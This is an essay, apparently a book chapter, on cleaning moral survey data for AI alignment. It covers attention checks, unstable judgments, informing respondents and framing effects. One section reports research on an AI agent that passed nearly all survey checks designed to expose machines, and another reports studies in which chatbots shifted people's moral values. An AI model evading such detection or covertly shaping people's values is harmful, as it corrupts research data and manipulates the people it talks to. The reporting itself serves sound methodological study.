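But filtering didn't make answers to single questions reliable. In the US and UK, 18–20% agreed that we should create hell, compared with 51–57% in the other four countries. Pakistan's data still contained many inconsistent answers, although only 13% of its respondents had passed the filters. So the researchers counted people as endorsing the creation of hell only if they also said that the worst people should suffer "Forever" and that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. By this measure, 11–14% of respondents in the US, the UK and Pakistan endorsed creating hell, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi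 Arabia and Turkey.

The combined measure guards well against random clicking. Agreement covered three of the seven points on the scale, "Forever" was the last of eleven options, and nearly any slider position met the remaining condition. A random clicker would meet all three conditions about 4% of the time (3/7 × 1/11), so even if every respondent had clicked at random, the result would have been well below 11%. This helps explain why the researchers got similar results for the combined measure with and without the attention checks.

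The measure is a weaker defence against someone who always picks the last option, since that person could meet all three conditions. The slider rule helps because it excludes anyone who drags both sliders to the far end, which gives a total of 200%. The measure can also miss sincere respondents. Someone who wants hell for a few dozen tyrants could truthfully answer that 0% of humanity belongs there.

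People can also pass the attention checks and still answer a different question from the one on the screen. The researchers suspect that many respondents, reading fast to earn more per hour, just indicated whether they were for or against evil people. No attention check would catch this. Asking about the same view in several ways gives some protection, and in this survey it probably improved the main result more than deleting two thirds of the sample did.

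In the survey, wanting to create hell correlated at 0.25 with a measure of sadism and at 0.26 to 0.37 with several items about fanaticism. Careless answers that remain after screening can produce correlations of this size between rare views. The views here were less rare and the worst respondents had been removed, so at least part of the link is probably real, but it may well be weaker than it looks.

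### Language models as respondents

A language model can follow instructions, keep its answers consistent and wait a plausible time before clicking. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents an AI agent that answers surveys by itself. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of data-quality checks, including instruction-following tasks, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose a machine.

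For moral surveys, such an agent is worse than a random clicker. Its answers don't split evenly, so the dilution formula can't correct for them. And because it passes checks more reliably than careful people do, screening increases its share of the sample. If 1,000 respondents include 750 careful people, 200 careless people and 50 agents, then about 547 careful people, 25 careless people and nearly all 50 agents remain after three independent checks of the kind described above. The agents' share rises from 5% to 8%. A designer who used this sample to guide an AI system would be training it partly on another AI system's output.

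Researchers dispute how often this happens outside experiments. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that people conflate very different things. A person may use a chatbot to help with a written answer, or may give an agent a link to a survey and let it fill in the answers, which is what Westwood demonstrated. It is much harder for an agent to join a survey platform, build up a credible history and keep taking surveys unnoticed with no human involved, and Rothschild and colleagues say that Westwood never tested this. They also object that he withheld his code. Publishing a tool for faking surveys would be risky, but without the code other researchers can't check the result.

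The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected this reply, and two of the reply's authors have worked for or advised Prolific. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study whose conclusion was "not yet", and three of that study's authors have similar ties. An outside researcher, Natalia Pinzón, called the study rigorous but thought coordinated fraud by humans was part of a broader problem. The people best placed to look for agents on a platform often have a stake in finding none, so independent tests would be more useful than further argument. The tests would also need to be repeated as agents improve.

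Many survey answers that look automated may come from people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how a researcher named Litman traced apparent bots to people in other countries who spoke little or no English and filled in surveys for money. Some of them bought and sold MTurk worker identities. Kay's data fit this account. When he asked participants whether they were a large language model, everyone on Connect said no. In the open MTurk sample, 37% said "yes" and another 27% said "English", perhaps because they thought he was asking what language they spoke. A "yes" from someone who speaks little English is poor evidence that a machine was answering.

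Rothschild and colleagues point to platforms that track each member's identity and behaviour over time, verify their device, and look for suspicious patterns across many accounts. These defences are more promising than checks that rely on someone's answers in a single survey, and they could expose both agents and people with bought identities. However, the reply gives no figures for how many they catch, and researchers who buy a sample usually can't run such tests themselves. They can ask the platform what it checks, and they can pay for a small sample recruited in person or by post. If that sample's answers differ sharply from the online ones, the researchers have reason to investigate before treating the online answers as human moral judgments.

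## Telling noise from a change of mind

Even attentive people sometimes answer the same moral question differently on different days, so removing careless and automated answers doesn't make the rest consistent. Boerstler and colleagues repeatedly showed participants the kidney pair from the opening example over two weeks, and on average people's answers differed from their usual one 14% of the time.

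Averaging a person's repeated answers reduces the effect of slips and moods. But if they changed their mind between answers, the average mixes their current view with one they no longer hold. The answers alone often don't show whether a difference is noise or a change of mind.

### How often people change their answers

For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues recruited 1,410 people to judge kidney patients in five sessions, about two days apart. 1,227 passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only those 404. People who keep coming back may be more conscientious than those who drop out, so the study may understate how much people waver.

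Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, with each patient described by eight features. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the patients' sides reshuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. In two of the six, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and four were tied. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

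For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated a participant's response stability:

**response stability = times the person chose their more frequent answer / times they saw the pair**

Someone who chose A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%, or an instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% across pairs and was higher where the trade-offs were harder.

These figures represent more inconsistency than they seem to. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, independently each time, any two of their answers will differ 32% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would score only 34–38% over six to ten showings, because one patient would usually be picked more often by luck. An average of 20% is therefore more than half the score expected from random answers.

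Boerstler and colleagues had earlier run two smaller studies, which analyzed 19 and 52 participants over up to ten sessions each. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. In the larger study, they gave their usual answer on disputed pairs 86–88% of the time, and only five of the 52 participants answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

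Misplaced clicks explain little of this, since participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients also explains little, since one pair with 99% stability differed in all five features, as did the three disputed pairs. The closeness of the patients' scores mattered more. When Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights, they found that people wavered most between patients with similar scores. The kidney proposal's scoring formula predicts this, since it has participants choosing the higher-scoring patient only 86% of the time when the gap is 1.8 points.

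### When a decision rule changes

Response stability covers only the repeated pairs. To find out whether people had changed how they decide, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session. They then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs, and corrected for agreement by luck:

**model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

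If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (the correlation between time gap and agreement was −0.12), which is weak evidence that people's rules change over time.

Low model stability doesn't prove that a person's rule has changed. Sixty choices are not many for estimating eight weights, so the estimates will vary between sessions even if the person's rule stays the same. Boerstler and colleagues tried to allow for this by simulating respondents who followed a fixed rule without error. Models of the same simulated respondent from different sessions agreed on 88–89% of pairs, against about 80% for real participants. Boerstler and colleagues took the difference as evidence that people change their rules. But real people also make mistakes, which would lower the agreement even if their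 rules stayed the same. A better comparison would be a simulated respondent with fixed weights who errs as often as real people do.

They also found that models of different people agreed on 73–75% of pairs, so people seemed to agree with themselves only about six percentage points more than with strangers. This probably understates how consistent people are, because the models used to compare a person with themselves were fitted to one session each, which made them less accurate than the models used to compare strangers, which were fitted to all of each person's sessions.

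### Two people with the same score

Suppose Ruth answers A, A, B, B over four sessions, and Omar answers A, B, A, B. Both chose each patient twice, so each has a response stability of 50%, but only Ruth's answers look like a change of mind.

Even Ruth's answers are weak evidence of a change of mind. Two As and two Bs can come in six orders, and two of those, AABB and BBAA, have a single switch. Someone who answered at random and gave two of each would therefore have a one-in-three chance of switching only once, as Ruth did. With ten sessions and five answers of each kind, that chance falls below 1%.

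Asking the same question twice within a session also helps. If Ruth changed her mind between the second and third sessions, her answers should be AA, AA, BB, BB. If Omar is wavering, he should contradict himself about as often within a session as between sessions. Keswani and colleagues collected answers in this form, but response stability counts both kinds of contradiction together. Researchers who want to detect changes of mind should count them separately. Agreement within a session doesn't prove that a view is settled, because people may remember what they said ten minutes ago, and a bad mood can last all session.

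### Simpler rules and random variation

Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on each kind of stability, which gave four groups:

| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable responses** | 147 people, who relied on few features and increasingly on one | 49 people, who began with more features and then simplified |
| **Unstable responses** | 55 people, who used many features throughout | 153 people, who used many features and kept changing their weights |

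To measure simplification, the researchers calculated the entropy of each person's weights, which is zero if one feature has all the weight and about 2.1 if all eight are weighted equally. In both groups with stable responses, entropy fell over the sessions.

Simplification could be an improvement. Someone who has judged a hundred pairs may have discovered that life expectancy is what they care about, in which case a designer should prefer their later answers. But they may also be tired and looking at one feature to finish faster, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which has happened.

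One result is weak evidence of tiredness. After the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them, and people in the two simplifying groups reported using more features than their choices reflected. Someone who had decided that the other features were irrelevant would presumably have rated them low. But the difference between groups was borderline, and participants' rankings and written descriptions showed no clear difference.

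Random variation could plausibly explain why 153 people were unstable on both measures. They answered faster than the other unstable group, which suggests less deliberation, though speed is an uncertain sign of quality. The researchers also report that this group's weights shifted more and more across sessions, with a correlation of 0.74, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because their measure adds up all the changes so far and can only rise.

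### What instability does to predictions

Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The gap was five points for GPT-2, a language model that the researchers trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual models in every group.

A designer shouldn't attribute all of these prediction errors to flaws in the models. If someone departs from their settled view 20% of the time, a perfect model of that view will still mispredict 20% of their answers. A designer who tried to eliminate those errors would be trying to predict the person's moods.

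Whether errors increase over time is more revealing, because noise at a constant rate would leave the error rate flat. For the least stable group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session became significantly less accurate as participants answered more questions, and the decline for the model trained on the second session narrowly missed significance. The effect is modest. For models trained on the first session, a tenfold increase in the number of questions since training adds about three percentage points of error. These people's views may have drifted, or their answers may have become noisier as they lost interest.

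### A third round of answers

Moral judgments are also unstable in cases that don't involve kidney patients. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 participants sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can cause one death to save five people. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, then rated the same dilemmas about a week later with the characters' names changed.

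On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale. The share was 8% in the case of a surgeon who could kill a patient for their organs and 20% in the case of someone who could divert poisonous gas. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, so most weren't small adjustments by people near the middle.

After another week, 241 participants answered a third time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reasoned that if people had changed their minds for a reason, the change should last. Instead, participants who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again in the third. The researchers concluded that changes generally didn't persist.

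That conclusion is too strong, because the odds compare people who reversed with people who didn't, and don't measure how many reversals lasted. Given overall reversal rates of 14% and then 12%, the odds imply that roughly a third of those who reversed once reversed again. If every reversal were a random error around a fixed view, we should expect half to reverse again, because the error is equally likely to have come in the first round or the second, and only an error in the second leads people to reverse again. If every reversal were a lasting change of mind, hardly anyone would reverse again. So the data suggest a mixture of noise and changes that lasted at least a week.

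About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals.

A lasting change in someone's moral judgment may not be a reasoned one. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a chatbot caused lasting shifts in people's moral ratings, and suggests that people may not notice such influence. A designer who kept every lasting change would keep these too, although some participants might reject them if they knew a chatbot had prompted them.

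### When people have to choose

Surveys can also produce instability by leaving out an answer. Suppose someone thinks two patients have equally good claims and would flip a coin every time. If the survey includes a coin flip as an option, they give the same answer in every session. If it doesn't, they may choose patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday, and look inconsistent although their view never changed.

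McElfresh and colleagues, in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what the extra option does. They gave two groups the same 15 pairs of patients, and allowed only one group to flip a coin. Across all 15 pairs, the answers were:

| | For the more popular patient | For the less popular patient | Coin flips | More popular patient's share, ignoring flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | not offered | 83% |
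| Could flip a coin (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 | 89% |

When people were forced to choose, the more popular patient got 83% of the votes. Counting each flip as half a vote for each patient gives 77%, though the two figures should match if indecisive people choose at random when forced. Ignoring the flips doesn't give 83% either.

The effect was clearest on individual questions. In one pair, nobody who could flip a coin chose the less popular patient, but nine of the 60 people without that option did. There can't have been many careless clickers among these MTurk participants, because random clicking would also have led some people to choose that patient when a coin was available.

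Forcing people to choose can also make a weak preference look strong. In another pair, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient, but 35 of the 62 who could flip a coin instead did so.

To explain forced answers, McElfresh and colleagues assume that an indecisive person either reconsiders until they favour someone or picks at random. Suppose a person would choose A 50% of the time, B 10% of the time, and a coin flip the other 40%. Without the coin flip option, they will choose B 17% of the time if they reconsider and 30% if they pick at random. Either way, their answers to the same question will contradict each other more often. The experiment asked each person about each pair only once, so it doesn't measure this increase directly.

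Giving participants the option to flip a coin is an easy improvement, but researchers still have to interpret the flips. In a second experiment, 106 participants flipped at least once. For 29 of them, the best-fitting model was one in which people flip when the patients seem about equal. For another 22, it was one in which people flip when both patients seem deserving, even if one seems more so. These people might not accept a lottery as a summary of their view.

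### Which answer to keep

Designers can correct for instability only if they ask people the same question more than once, and few do. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of over 80,000 papers in a computational linguistics archive, of which 56 reported whether the same person gave the same answer at different times. Many of those papers collected no human judgments, but such reporting is clearly rare.

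With repeated answers in hand, the right correction depends on why they differ:

| Correction | Ruth (A, A, B, B) | Omar (A, B, A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest answer | B, which is right if she reconsidered and wrong if she got tired | B, only because the survey ended on that day |
| Average the answers | A tie, which may never have been her view | A tie, which is a fair description |
| Discard the answers | Loses what may be a clear present view | Loses the information that he finds the case close |

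*Constructive Alignment* (2026) favours the later view, and proposes judging outcomes by whether the person endorses them at the end of a chosen period. If Ruth reconsidered, this respects her new view. But the choice of period can determine the result, and the proposal would also count a view that someone manipulated her into holding.

Averaging is closer to standard practice in training language models on people's choices between responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that the usual method treats each choice as a noisy sample of a stable preference, which enough choices will reveal. That works for Omar. There is also a case for averaging when someone's values really have changed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the philosopher Pettigrew's view that rational choice should weigh the values of our past, present and anticipated future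 selves. On that view, Ruth's earlier answers count because they reflect values she once held, and someone has to decide how much weight to give them.

Discarding judgments makes most sense when people may have no settled view to recover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds inconsistent ratings in two widely used datasets and argues that some may not reflect well-formed preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same chatbot responses twice, three days apart. They favoured the same response both times in 68% of the 75 comparisons, but in only 59% of the 29 where they had first called one response slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on comparisons where someone had called a response much better.

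Discarding close cases is reasonable for building a reliable test, but it is a poor way to learn someone's moral views. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close cases are the most informative about where a person draws the line. Without them, designers are left mainly with cases that people find easy, and a surgeon is unlikely to need help with those.

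## Supplying facts that respondents lack

A respondent who reads every question and answers consistently can still be wrong about the facts. To correct for this, researchers have to find out or predict what the person would say if they were better informed.

The most famous prediction of this kind is Justice Thurgood Marshall's in *Furman v. Georgia*, the 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court halted executions. He wrote that an average citizen who knew all the available facts would find capital punishment "shocking to his conscience and sense of justice". He had in mind evidence that executions don't deter murder, that they cost more than life imprisonment, that they fall disproportionately on poor and minority defendants, and that courts sometimes condemn innocent people. Public opinion mattered legally because the Court had tied the meaning of "cruel and unusual" punishment to society's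 evolving standards of decency. But in November 1972, half of those polled by Gallup favoured the death penalty for murder.

Marshall agreed with another justice that the prediction was speculative, but he thought judges could still make a reasonable guess at what their fellow citizens would knowingly tolerate, and could check it against the attitudes of people the public regards as ethical leaders. Social scientists have since tried to replace the guess with data. Cochran's *Marshall Hypotheses* separates three claims they test: people who know more about the death penalty support it less, giving people information turns them against it, and information has no effect on those who support it as retribution.

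### What informed people said

Vidmar and Sarat (1976) ran the first test, reported in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*. They surveyed 181 adults in Amherst, Massachusetts, about the death penalty, and had some of them read two essays of about 1,500 words. One was mainly about the death penalty's lack of a deterrent effect. The other covered racial and economic bias in sentencing, the mental state of prisoners on death row, and what happens during a hanging, an electrocution or a gassing. Others read an essay on an unrelated subject. Everyone then answered the survey questions again.

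*The Effect of Biased Information on the Malleability of Death Penalty Opinion* (Kennedy-Kollar, 2008) reports that support for the death penalty fell significantly among people who read essays giving only the case against it, but not far enough to leave a majority opposed. People who favoured retribution mostly did not change their minds.

In *Gregg v. Georgia*, the 1976 case that allowed executions to resume, Marshall cited this study as evidence that informed opinion would differ significantly from uninformed opinion, which is a fair reading. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that the study confirmed the Marshall hypothesis, which they quote as the claim that better-informed Americans would find the death penalty "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". The study didn't confirm that. Some people changed their minds after reading one side's case, but most didn't come to the view Marshall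 predicted.

Later tests don't establish the stronger claim. In 1981, Vidmar and a colleague gave Canadian students two weeks of reading, again mostly against the death penalty, and this time a majority ended up opposed. But only 21 students took part. At the start, ten were in favour, four were undecided and seven were opposed, so the four undecided students could have produced the majority without any supporters changing sides.

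The criminologist Robert Bohm gave people far more information in a month-long course on the death penalty that he taught at a university in Alabama in the 1980s. According to Kennedy-Kollar, the results consistently showed some movement in the direction Marshall predicted, but it didn't last. *Knowledge and death penalty opinion* (Bohm, Clark and Aveni, 1991) found that informed students opposed the death penalty on some measures and not on others, and that knowledge had little effect on support based on retribution. Even the short-term effect is hard to interpret, because the students had chosen the course and Bohm told them at the outset that he opposed the death penalty.

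In her own experiment, Kennedy-Kollar gave 187 criminal justice students in New York a lecture that was either entirely for the death penalty or entirely against it. Support rose in both groups. Students who had favoured the death penalty did not change their views, whichever lecture they heard, while those who had opposed it became less opposed, even after hearing only arguments against it. *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010), the published version, concludes that the data support the opposite of Marshall's claim.

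I am cautious about that conclusion because no group heard an unrelated lecture, so the rise might have come from something else, such as answering the same survey twice.

The result also doesn't fit the usual rival to Marshall's hypothesis, biased assimilation, which is the tendency to accept evidence for one's own view and dismiss evidence against it. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence on deterrence, and each side became more convinced of its view. If biased assimilation were at work, the death penalty opponents in Kennedy-Kollar's study should also have become more opposed, but they became less so.

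### Facts that bear on a person's reasons

The tests make more sense if we ask why people support the death penalty. Thomas, in *Eighth Amendment Challenges to the Death Penalty*, distinguishes the belief that some crimes deserve death, whether or not executions do any good, from the belief that executions deter criminals. Evidence against deterrence undermines only the second belief. Someone who holds the first can accept this evidence and still support the death penalty without reasoning badly.

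Innocence is different, because a person who thinks murderers deserve to die presumably also thinks that innocent people don't. Lambert and Clarke (2001), in *The Impact of Information*, had 730 students read an essay on deterrence, on innocence or on an unrelated subject. Only the innocence essay significantly reduced support for the death penalty, and the effect was small. *Executing the Innocent* reports that information about wrongful convictions lowered support at every point on the scale, and many of the people in that study probably believed in retribution. So Marshall may have been too quick to conclude that information doesn't change retributivists' minds, since the facts they read may just not have been relevant to their views.

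Marshall had a separate answer to people who still wanted retribution once they knew the facts. He held that killing someone because they deserve it denies their dignity, and that the Constitution forbids excessive punishment even if the public favours it. This is a moral and legal argument for overruling informed opinion. A designer who wants to remove informed respondents' retributive judgments from a dataset would need a similar argument, because the removal wouldn't correct for ignorance.

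### Informing people at random

The cleanest way to measure the effect of a fact is a randomised experiment:

1. Recruit a sample and randomly divide it into groups.
2. Give one group the facts, and give another a text of similar length on something else. Further groups can receive more facts or fewer.
3. Ask everyone the same moral question.
4. Quiz everyone on the facts, to see whether the information got through.
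5. Compare the groups' answers.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in their values, education and everything else, so researchers don't have to measure those things. They still have to assume that the text changed only what people know. But a vivid description of an electrocution disgusts people as well as informing them, and readers who can tell what the researchers think may give answers that agree with them. The kidney project's planned comparison of respondents with different amounts of information depends on the same assumption.

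The comparison also shows only the net effect of the facts. Suppose 60% of the uninformed group favour some policy and 50% of the informed group do. The facts may have turned 10% of people against it, or turned 25% against it and 15% towards it. A designer who wants a model of each person's informed judgment needs to know which people changed their minds. To find out, researchers have to question the same people before and after giving them the facts, or use a statistical model.

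### Predicting informed answers from a quiz

Another approach estimates informed opinions without informing anyone. Researchers ask a sample for their opinions, their background and the answers to a factual quiz. They fit a model that predicts each person's opinion from their background and quiz score. Then they set everyone's score to the maximum, leave everything else unchanged, and use the model to predict each person's opinion again. The average of these predictions estimates what the public would think if it were fully informed. The method is inexpensive, works on existing surveys, and gives a prediction for each person.

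The method assumes that well-informed and badly informed people with the same measured background would agree, on average, if they knew the same things. This fails when informed people also have different values. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people, half of whom believe in retribution. Among believers 80% support the death penalty, and among everyone else 30% do, however much they know. Facts change nobody's mind. But believers in retribution happen to be less informed:

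| | Uninformed | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Believe in retribution | 400 people, 320 support | 100 people, 80 support |
| Don't believe in it | 200 people, 60 support | 300 people, 90 support |
| Everyone | 600 people, 63% support | 400 people, 42.5% support |

Actual support is 55%. A model that omits beliefs about retribution will use the informed column to estimate what everyone would think if informed, and predict 42.5% support. The prediction turns a majority into a minority, even though more information would not change anyone's answer. The predicted drop comes from replacing uninformed respondents' values with those of informed respondents, not from correcting ignorance.

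Researchers can fix this example by asking about retribution and comparing people within each row, where information makes no difference. In real data they can't be sure that they have measured every value that matters. They can also control for too much. If learning about wrongful convictions makes some people give up on retribution, then comparing only people with the same view of retribution hides part of information's effect. A small randomised experiment on the same question is a good check. If informing people changes their judgments much less than the model predicts, differences in values probably explain much of the gap, though people may also not have absorbed the briefing.

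### Deliberative polling

A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, adds discussion. Organisers poll a random sample of the public, send them briefing materials, and bring them together. Participants talk in small groups with a moderator and question experts who disagree with each other. Then they answer the original poll questions again.

By then, participants have had a chance to hear objections and ask about whatever they didn't understand. We can treat their new verdicts as the public's informed view only if we assume that the facts and arguments changed their minds, and that people who stayed at home would have changed in the same way. Confident speakers and a wish to fit in could also change people's verdicts. Comparing participants with a group that only reads the briefing would show how much the discussion changes verdicts, but not whether it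 does so through understanding or social pressure.

Private voting is a sensible precaution. In one version of Bohm's course, students publicly declared their position on the death penalty at the start of each class, and their opinions were more resistant to change.

Savulescu and colleagues would inform policy with both large surveys and deliberation by small groups of citizens. The groups can clarify what the survey answers mean and which principles lie behind them, and policymakers then test the results against ethical theories. For training an AI system, combining surveys with small groups seems more realistic than asking thousands of respondents to spend a weekend deliberating.

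### Saving non-disabled people first

It is often unclear which beliefs are factual, but all these methods treat it as clear. Savulescu and colleagues mention research in which people choosing whom to save in an emergency consistently favored non-disabled people over disabled people, even when the disability was mild. Many people think a disability makes life much worse. But there is considerable evidence that most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they were disabled, and in surveys disabled people report high satisfaction with their lives.

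Three analysts could train three different systems from the same answers. One would conclude that respondents were trying to save the life with more well-being in it but got a fact wrong, and would correct the verdict. Another would conclude that respondents care about what a person is able to do, whether or not the person is satisfied, and would leave the verdict alone. The third would call the verdict prejudice, as some critics do, and delete it whatever respondents believe about life satisfaction.

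An experiment could narrow the disagreement. Suppose 80% of uninformed respondents choose to save the non-disabled person, compared with 65% of respondents who have read the survey findings. If disability made no difference, the figure would be 50%, so the findings would have removed half of the preference, and the first analyst would be right about that half. Researchers could then ask the informed respondents who still chose the non-disabled person whether they believed the findings. They could also tell another group to assume that both people will be equally satisfied with their lives. Anyone who accepts that assumption and still prefers to save the non-disabled person has some other reason.

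The experiment can't show whether the other reason is a value or a prejudice. It also doesn't help with a respondent who accepts the findings but replies that disabled people have got used to a worse life. This respondent agrees with the first analyst about how satisfied disabled people are, but not about whether satisfaction is what makes a life go well. Further surveys of disabled people won't settle that disagreement.

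### Who writes the briefing?

Whoever decides which facts respondents lack can influence the result. *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* criticises earlier researchers for assuming that there was an objective set of facts about the death penalty to give respondents. The evidence on deterrence, for example, was disputed. A year after *Furman*, the economist Isaac Ehrlich tentatively estimated that each execution might have saved eight lives. Marshall replied that the effect disappeared if one left out the last five years of data. A 1976 briefing could have omitted Ehrlich's estimate, presented it alone, or presented it with the criticism, all without saying anything false.

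Full-information theories of value ask what a person would want if they knew everything, so in principle they avoid the problem of choosing which facts to supply. Survey researchers have to choose because they have only a few minutes of each respondent's attention.

Opposing sides could write the briefing together. Each side would pick the facts it thinks most important and challenge the other's claims, and the briefing would mark whatever they can't agree on as disputed. This is much better than leaving it to one researcher, and it would have caught the one-sided essays of 1976. But someone still has to decide who counts as a side. A briefing on disability by doctors and health economists could look balanced yet contain nothing from disabled people. Giving each side equal space can also mislead respondents when the evidence strongly favors one side.

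Another reply is to let respondents decide whether a fact matters to them, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose. It would be better to ask before they learn the fact, for example, "Would it affect your view if the death penalty did, or did not, deter murder?" People who say yes have then agreed that deterrence matters before they know the finding. Kennedy-Kollar describes an experiment in which people rated invented studies about homosexuality as better research when the findings matched their existing attitudes. Someone who has just read that executions don't deter murder may likewise decide that deterrence never mattered to them. Some people will misjudge what would change their view, so researchers should record answers from both before and after and look at the cases where they differ.

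Language models could make briefings cheaper and more responsive, since a model can answer each respondent's questions. But a model can also stress different facts to different people, which makes the briefing harder for opposing sides to check in advance. In the 2026 experiment, short chatbot conversations produced lasting changes in people's moral ratings, so changes after such a briefing may not all come from knowing more facts. To test this, researchers could give one group the facts as a plain list and have another group discuss the same facts with a model. If the conversations shift moral judgments more than the list does, but both groups do equally well on a quiz about the facts, the extra shift probably came from persuasion.

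## Removing bias from wording, order and irrelevant features

A respondent can be attentive, consistent and well informed and still give a biased answer. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's definition of bias covers two kinds. A judgment is procedurally biased if it changes with the wording of the question or the order of the cases, although the facts stay the same. It is substantively biased if it responds to something about the people involved that shouldn't count, such as their race, sex, wealth or looks. Researchers can detect procedural bias by asking the same question in two ways, but they have to decide which features shouldn't count before they can detect substantive bias.

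### How much wording and order matter

The best-known framing effect comes from a problem published in 1981 by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. In their experiment, 72% of people chose the certain option. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it.

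*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same outcomes either positively or negatively. When different groups saw the two wordings, their answers differed by half a standard deviation on average, roughly the difference between 60% of people choosing an option under one wording and 40% under the other. However, a suspicious number of results only just reached statistical significance, and small studies with weak results seemed to be missing. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22 standard deviations, or about 55% against 45%. The correction adds 93 hypothetical studies to make the results symmetrical, so the lower figure is also uncertain. About 85% of the effects came from the disease problem or variants of it, so the average is a poor guide to other moral questions.

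The order in which people consider cases also affects their moral judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one case, someone can flip a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the other two, someone can push a hiker into its path or drop a person there through a trapdoor. Each participant rated the switch case and one of the other two from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

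Flipping the switch got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, which moved it from the good side of neutral to the bad side. Ratings for pushing the hiker depended much less on order, at 5.5 and 5.2. People were also less likely to give switching and pushing the same rating if they saw the switch first (24%) than if they saw it second (45%).

The philosophers did no better than the other academics. In a version of the disease problem, 79% of them chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths and 32% when they were described in terms of lives saved. The researchers made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. These participants took about twice as long, but wording and order influenced them just as much. Designers therefore can't rely on expert respondents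 or a request to think carefully to remove these effects.

### Do framing effects make moral judgments unreliable?

Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that we shouldn't trust moral intuitions that are subject to framing effects unless they have independent support, because if someone would give opposite verdicts on the same case under two wordings, one of the verdicts must be wrong.

Demaree-Cotton (2014) argues in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that the answer depends on how often framing changes people's verdicts. She estimates this by comparing groups given different framings. In one study, participants judged a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Of those who read about him lying to a stranger first, 88% thought it worse to lie to a friend, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. She takes this to mean that order determined the answer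 for 22% of people. The significant effects she collected averaged about 20%, so about 80% of people would have given the same answer either way. She is inclined to think this is reliable enough to justify a belief until someone finds a reason to doubt it. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unacceptable error rate was 45%.

McDonald, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues object that a difference between groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their answer. Suppose 60% of people accept an action under one wording and 40% under another. This could happen if 20% of people would switch, all in the same direction, or if 80% would switch, 50% one way and 30% the other.

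In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow (2016) points out that people can also be consistently wrong. If 20% of people would give opposite verdicts under two wordings, and half the sample sees each wording, then at least 10% of the verdicts must be wrong, but this doesn't show that the other 90% are right.

Andow mainly argues that framing can change how strongly people hold a view without changing the view itself. On a six-point scale of agreement, someone who moves from 1.2 to 2.5 disagrees both times, but less firmly the second time. Such changes matter for theorising because people often feel pulled in two directions and go with the stronger pull. They matter at least as much to a designer trying to learn how people weigh considerations against each other.

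The designer also needs to know which judgments framing affects. A shift of 20 percentage points leaves a 90% majority intact but reverses a 55% majority. Demaree-Cotton expects weaker effects where people have strong opinions, and the small effect of order on the pushing case fits this. So framing probably distorts the evidence most in disputed cases.

Researchers have to show both versions to the same people to find out who changes their answer. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. McDonald and colleagues found only 19 articles that used this design. The average effect in those articles was 0.67, which isn't directly comparable with the 0.50 for separate groups because the two statistics use different standard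 deviations.

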